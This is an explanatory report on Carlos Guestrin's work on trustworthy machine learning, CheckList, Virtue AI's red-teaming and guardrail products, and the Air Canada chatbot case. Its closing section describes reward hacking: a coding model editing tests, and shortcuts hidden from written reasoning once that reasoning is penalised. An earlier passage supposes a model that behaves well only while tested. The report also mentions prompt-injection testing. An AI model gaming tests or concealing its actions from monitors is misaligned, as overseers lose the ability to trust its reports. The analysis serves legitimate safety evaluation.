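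The services of 2019 are long out of date, but the method remains relevant. Kelly and colleagues found in 2026 that strong models still make mistakes on close variants of easy questions.

CheckList also helped people who already tested carefully. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for one of the services came up with roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about. Ribeiro, by then at Microsoft Research, and his colleagues helped implement the tests, so a team working alone might have run fewer.

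In a small controlled study, eighteen people spent two hours, including instructions, testing a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The six who worked without help found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing. The six who also received short descriptions of the abilities found an average of 5.5, and the six who received the templates as well found 6.2. Most of the gain therefore came from having a list of things to look for. Such a list also partly addresses the "unknown unknowns", because somebody else may have thought of a problem that the team would have missed, but Ribeiro and colleagues say theirs is not exhaustive.

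One weakness of the comparison with software is that programmers usually expect a program to pass every test before release, but no language model does, so someone has to decide which failures matter. Ribeiro and colleagues had their testers rate each bug from 1 to 5, with 5 for a bug that no model in use should have. That is reasonable, but it means that even rigorous testing ends in a human judgement about acceptable risk. Passing the tests also proves little. When the commercial services passed simple fairness tests such as "I am a black woman.", Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that they were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

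### Trust in diabetes care

Guestrin also discussed trust in the February 2022 interview with Russ Altman. The notes to its reissue, The Future of Everything's *Best of* (2024), list chapters on three core components of trust, on the difficulty of turning them into working features, on open source and on healthcare. They also link to a study of patients' trust in their physicians, which Guestrin compares with his work on AI. Most patients can't check a doctor's reasoning in detail, so the comparison suggests that people can reasonably trust what they don't fully understand if they have other evidence of competence.

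The notes on open source emphasise shared knowledge and collaboration, and they link to XGBoost, Guestrin's open-source machine learning project. Openness also helps with competence, because one team can run another team's tests on its own model, as with CheckList, which is also open source. However, open code alone does not reveal what data a model learned from.

The healthcare example is a project at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford for people with type 1 diabetes, many of whom wear sensors that track their blood sugar. In *Algorithm-Enabled, Personalized Glucose Management for Type 1 Diabetes at the Population Scale*, Scheinker, Gu and colleagues (2022) set out to develop a tool that uses sensor data to identify patients whom clinicians should contact. Guestrin co-wrote a later paper with Zaharieva, Senanayake and colleagues (2023), *Adding glycemic and physical activity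 metrics to a multimodal algorithm-enabled decision-support tool*, about adding exercise data to the hospital's software. *A Quantitative Framework for Evaluating the Performance of Algorithm-Directed Whole-Population Remote Patient Monitoring* (2026) describes this kind of programme, in which algorithms direct clinicians to young people whose glucose control is getting worse, and diabetes educators then contact them. Guestrin was not involved in the 2022 or 2026 papers.

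Here the software selects which patients get attention, and people decide what to do next. The educator will probably notice if it flags a patient who is doing well, but if it misses one who is doing badly, perhaps nobody looks. Explanations of the flagged cases can't reveal those misses, so the clinic needs to test for them separately. The clinic also has to choose the threshold for flagging patients. A lower threshold catches more problems but gives each educator more work. The 2026 framework tracks workload, glucose control and delays in review side by side, so the clinic can see this trade-off when it chooses.

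### Whose values?

That choice belongs to what Guestrin calls alignment, the least developed of his three conditions. The chapter list in Class Central's *How Can You Trust Machine Learning?* shows that he presented Adaptive Loss Alignment after CheckList in the Stanford HAI seminar. Huang, Zhai and colleagues, including Guestrin, developed the method at Apple and described it in *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (2019).

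The method deals with a technical gap. During training, a model adjusts itself to reduce a quantity called the loss, which developers choose partly because it is mathematically convenient. What they care about is some other measure, such as the share of wrong answers. Huang and colleagues add a second program that changes the loss as training goes on. After each change it receives a reward:

r = sign(M_before − M_after)

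M is the error the developers care about, measured on data kept out of ordinary training. The program receives a reward of +1 if the error fell and −1 if it rose, so it learns which changes to the loss reduce the error.

This aligns training with a measure someone has already chosen, but it doesn't establish whether that measure is good. If the newsgroup team had used it with held-out accuracy as the measure, it would have rewarded reliance on the word "Posting".

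The seminar then covered larger models, for which the gap is increasing according to one chapter title, and "Optimizing for multiple metrics". The value judgement is hard to avoid when there are several metrics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A is right for 97% of a majority group and 87% of a minority that makes up a fifth of users, while model B is right for 93% of both. Model A has the higher overall accuracy, 95% against 93%, but it has a ten-point accuracy gap between the groups. If a developer scores each model by its overall accuracy minus λ times this gap, A scores higher when λ is below 0.2 and B scores higher when it is above. An algorithm can find the best model for any λ, but people have to choose λ, and they may disagree.

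Guestrin does not say who should choose the values that AI reflects. At the GeekWire summit he described them as those "we aspire to", and in the seminar as those "we want to reflect in the world". The title of his interview on The Future of Everything refers to the values of an AI's users, but that wording is Stanford's. Users, developers and the people a model affects can want different things. For example, a judge is the user of a rearrest model, but the defendant has more to lose. Guestrin did raise the problem, since an early chapter of the seminar is titled "trust for whom?" In his abstracts he promises "algorithmic and human processes" that lead to better aligned systems, but neither the abstracts nor his papers from these years offer a way to settle a disagreement over values. GeekWire's report suggests that having a wider range of people build AI would bring more understanding of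 human diversity. More views would then be considered, but someone would still have to decide between them.

Many researchers use "alignment" for a different worry, that a highly capable system might pursue goals of its own and resist correction. A week after Guestrin's lecture in CS521, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt spoke in the same course about ensuring that future systems, whose behaviour may change abruptly as they grow, are "aligned with humans". Guestrin uses the word mainly for present systems and the people who choose their data and measures. Both problems can begin with training that rewards something other than what people want, but they need different tests. CheckList assumes that a model which handles a sentence correctly in a test will also do so in use, whereas a system with goals of its own might recognise the test and behave well only until it was over.

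## Virtue AI and the safety of large language models

In 2024 Guestrin returned to selling tools for checking AI, as he had at Dato, but now for large language models. He founded Virtue AI with three other academics: Bo Li of the University of Illinois, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and Sanmi Koyejo, Guestrin's colleague at Stanford. Li became chief executive, according to *Virtue AI*, a profile by Lightspeed, one of the company's investors.

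In April 2025 the company announced $30 million in funding, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Walden Catalyst Ventures. It had 20 employees at the time, according to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure*, and its customers included Uber.

### What the company sold

Language models are harder to test than the classifiers in Guestrin's early examples. SiliconANGLE's *Virtue AI raises $30M in funding for its AI safety tools* (2025) pointed out that these models may answer the same request differently each time. If a model replies harmfully to a request 1% of the time, a single test will almost certainly miss the problem, and 100 tests will still miss it more than a third of the time.

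Virtue AI's first product automated red teaming, or deliberately probing a system for failures. It ran more than 100 attack and test algorithms against a customer's application. Some tested for prompt injection, in which an attacker uses malicious instructions to trick a model into harmful output. Others checked for leaks of private data, security flaws in code the model had written, and breaches of laws such as the European Union's AI Act. The customer received a report that counted the problems by type and recommended fixes. SecurityWeek's *Virtue AI Attracts $30M Investment to Address Critical AI Deployment Risks* reports the company's claim that the tests fitted into developers' existing routines for building and releasing software.

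The second product was a guardrail, a separate check that ran while people used the application and blocked outputs that broke the customer's own rules or a government's regulations. SiliconANGLE compared it to a firewall.

The third product concerned agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as e-mail, databases and code. Accounts of it differ. Axios described it as a guardrail that protects agents, SiliconANGLE as a set of agents that Virtue AI supplied, and the company, in its press release, as a program that interprets security policies and regulations.

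By July 2026 the product was clearly a guardrail. Leiphone's *为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?"), a Chinese trade report, describes a gateway that limits which systems an agent can reach and checks its actions before and during execution. The report also explains that checking one output at a time isn't enough for agents, because an agent might read a file, call a tool and change a setting, and together these steps could leak data even if each looks reasonable alone.

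### The Air Canada case

Axios illustrated the need for such products with the case of a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 a customer named Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada did not grant bereavement fares to people who applied after travelling, and it refused to give him the refund.

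In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling compensated one customer and did not require Air Canada to change its fares, so Axios overstated it in writing that the company "is now legally obligated to offer that discount".

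The case is also an odd example of a security breach, which is how Axios presented it, because nobody attacked the chatbot. The chatbot may not even have used a large language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT came out and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked.

It is still a good example of misplaced trust. The answer was polite, plausible and on topic, so a guardrail that looked for abuse or leaked data would have let it through. To catch the mistake, the guardrail would have had to compare the answer with the airline's actual rule. A tester could also have found it by asking about each fare rule before release. A LIME-style explanation would probably have been useless to the customer, because highlighting the word "bereavement" would only have made the answer look more sensible. The reply linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal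 did not expect a customer to check one part of the airline's website against another.

### The company's claims

In the press release announcing its funding, Virtue AI promised to "eliminate the traditional tradeoff between AI innovation and security", and Li called the tradeoff a "false choice". Neither the release nor the Axios report on the funding quotes Guestrin, one of the founders, so these claims are the company's and Li's, not necessarily his.

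The promise is too strong, because any guardrail that makes mistakes involves a tradeoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot would produce a million replies a day, 1,000 of them harmful. A guardrail that catches 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones would stop 950 harmful replies, let 50 through and block 9,990 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of the blocked replies would be harmless. The customer could loosen the guardrail to block fewer harmless replies, but more harmful ones would then get through. Virtue AI's red-teaming product checked for overly strict guardrails, so the company evidently knew about the problem.

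The performance figures also come from the company. Virtue AI claimed to outperform its competitors "by orders of magnitude", but then said its guardrails performed 40–50% better, which is less than a factor of two, and didn't name a benchmark. It also claimed that they were over 30 times faster. SiliconANGLE reports that this figure compares the text guardrail with Llama Guard 3, a popular open-source alternative. A guardrail's speed affects how long it delays replies, but not how often it blocks the right ones.

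Li told Axios that Virtue AI could "provide the security layer" while its customers "just focus on the products". Customers still have to decide what their systems may do, even though a vendor can run tests that they lack the skill to design. In 2018, Guestrin had urged developers to think about the values their data carried into their products.

### The other founders leave for Meta

On 25 June 2026 Axios reported that Li, Song, Koyejo and other members of the Virtue AI team were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* does not name Guestrin among the hires or give any terms for the deal. Leiphone calls the deal closer to an acquisition of the team than of a product. Meta was already a Virtue AI customer and wanted help with the personal agents it was building.

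The arrangement lasted just over three months. On 2 October, Meta told Gold that it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026). Its spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said Meta's work on AI safety would continue.

It is unclear what became of Virtue AI or of Guestrin's job there. Lightspeed's undated profile lists the company as private and Guestrin as chief scientist, but it also names Li as chief executive, so it probably predates the move to Meta. The uncertainty matters for customers who took up Li's offer to leave security to Virtue AI, because attackers keep finding new methods and somebody has to keep the tests and guardrails up to date.

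### What Guestrin has said since 2023

Guestrin has far fewer published remarks on language models than the company does. The main one is from the February 2025 interview with Stanford HAI, where he said that more people could now build AI but lacked the foundations to do so in a "scalable, trustworthy way". Turning to users, he said that he has a good sense of whether ChatGPT is right when he asks it about AI, but when he asks about astrophysics, it answers with complete confidence and "I have no idea what I'm consuming." He asked what it would mean to "trust, verify, and depend on the reliability of this AI system", but did not answer the question.

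Guestrin may have said more on other occasions. Virtue AI's *CTRL+AI*, the programme for a company conference, lists him as a speaker and includes panels on ethics and trust in agents. The conference was scheduled for 4 June 2026 in San Francisco, according to TechIntelPro's *Virtue AI Announces CTRL+AI Conference on Agent Security & Trust* (2026), which quotes only Li. Stanford University's *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin* shows that he has also taught a course there called Ethics of Artificial Intelligence every year since 2022–23. None of these sources gives his view on agents, regulation or the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, and the company's marketing isn't evidence of what he thinks.

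The astrophysics remark points to a limit of explanations. LIME's opening example works because a doctor already knows that sneezing is evidence for flu. Somebody who knows no astrophysics can't tell good reasons from bad ones, however clearly a model presents them. A chatbot's confidence doesn't help either if it sounds equally sure of everything. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people did well on beer reviews with a numerical confidence score, which a fluent tone doesn't provide. For readers outside their own field, it is more useful to ask who else has checked the answer, and how.

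### Guardrails compared with explanations

Virtue AI's products shift much of that checking away from the reader. The table compares them with LIME and matches each tool to one of Guestrin's three conditions for trust: clarity, competence and alignment. The matching is this report's interpretation, not Guestrin's or the company's.

| Tool | Who decides what to do | Condition it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
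| LIME explanation | The person who reads it | Clarity |
| Red teaming | The developer who reads the report | Competence |
| Guardrail for a model | The guardrail, following the customer's policy | Alignment |
| Guardrail for an agent | The guardrail, following the customer's policy and permissions | Alignment |

Red teaming fits Guestrin's earlier work best. Like CheckList, it looks for faults that an average score hides, and it doesn't need access to the model's internals. The main difference is that CheckList tests ordinary abilities such as handling negation, while red teaming also includes deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds one request that works can send it thousands of times, so a failure that is rare among ordinary users can still do a lot of damage.

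Guardrails serve alignment only in a narrow sense. They block some of a model's outputs or actions without changing the model itself. They enforce the values of the organisation that wrote the policy, which may differ from those of the system's users. If a bank set its chatbot's guardrail to block any reply that helps customers complain, the guardrail would be working correctly when it blocked those replies.

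None of the products is primarily meant to provide clarity. A red-teaming report shows a developer which attacks succeeded, but it doesn't explain why the model gave an answer. A guardrail may give the user no information. When LIME highlights the snow in a photograph of a husky, a person can see that the reason is bad and reject the answer. But users never see the replies a guardrail blocks, so they can't judge whether blocking them was a mistake. Guardrails are also models, so they need the same testing as the models they monitor. A customer who buys both the tests and the guardrails from one company should want somebody else to check the results.

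There is still a reasonable case for letting guardrails decide. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions about whether to accept single answers. An agent may also take many steps in the time a person needs to read about one. When a mistake would be hard to undo, such as deleting a database, blocking the action is safer than explaining it afterwards. A guardrail could also avoid some of the loss of clarity by showing the rule it applied and letting the user ask a person to review the decision.

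### Can people rely on a model's written reasoning?

Many current language models write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer, so a reader can follow the steps and object to a bad one. This might explain the model's answer without LIME, but only if the model writes down the considerations that actually affect what it does.

Training could weaken that link. Suppose developers penalise a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might change a test instead of fixing the program that fails it. If the penalty depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid it either by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

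In a hypothetical example, a model takes 100 shortcuts before the penalty, with 90 stated in its reasoning, and 60 afterwards, with 20 stated. Developers who counted only the stated shortcuts would see a fall of more than three quarters, but the hidden ones would have risen from 10 to 40. A person who read all the reasoning after the penalty would catch only one shortcut in three.

LIME is less exposed to this problem because it uses the model's outputs rather than the model's explanation of them. Slack and colleagues did fool LIME, but their method requires a developer who intends to deceive, whereas a penalty on written reasoning could hide shortcuts even if the developers meant well.

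Developers therefore learn more when a model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut than when it mentions none. They also need to check what the model did. A guardrail that monitors an agent's files and tools doesn't depend on what the agent reports about its actions, but it may miss a shortcut that breaks no rule, such as editing a test file that the agent has permission to edit. The written reasoning could reveal that shortcut, unless training has led the model to omit it.
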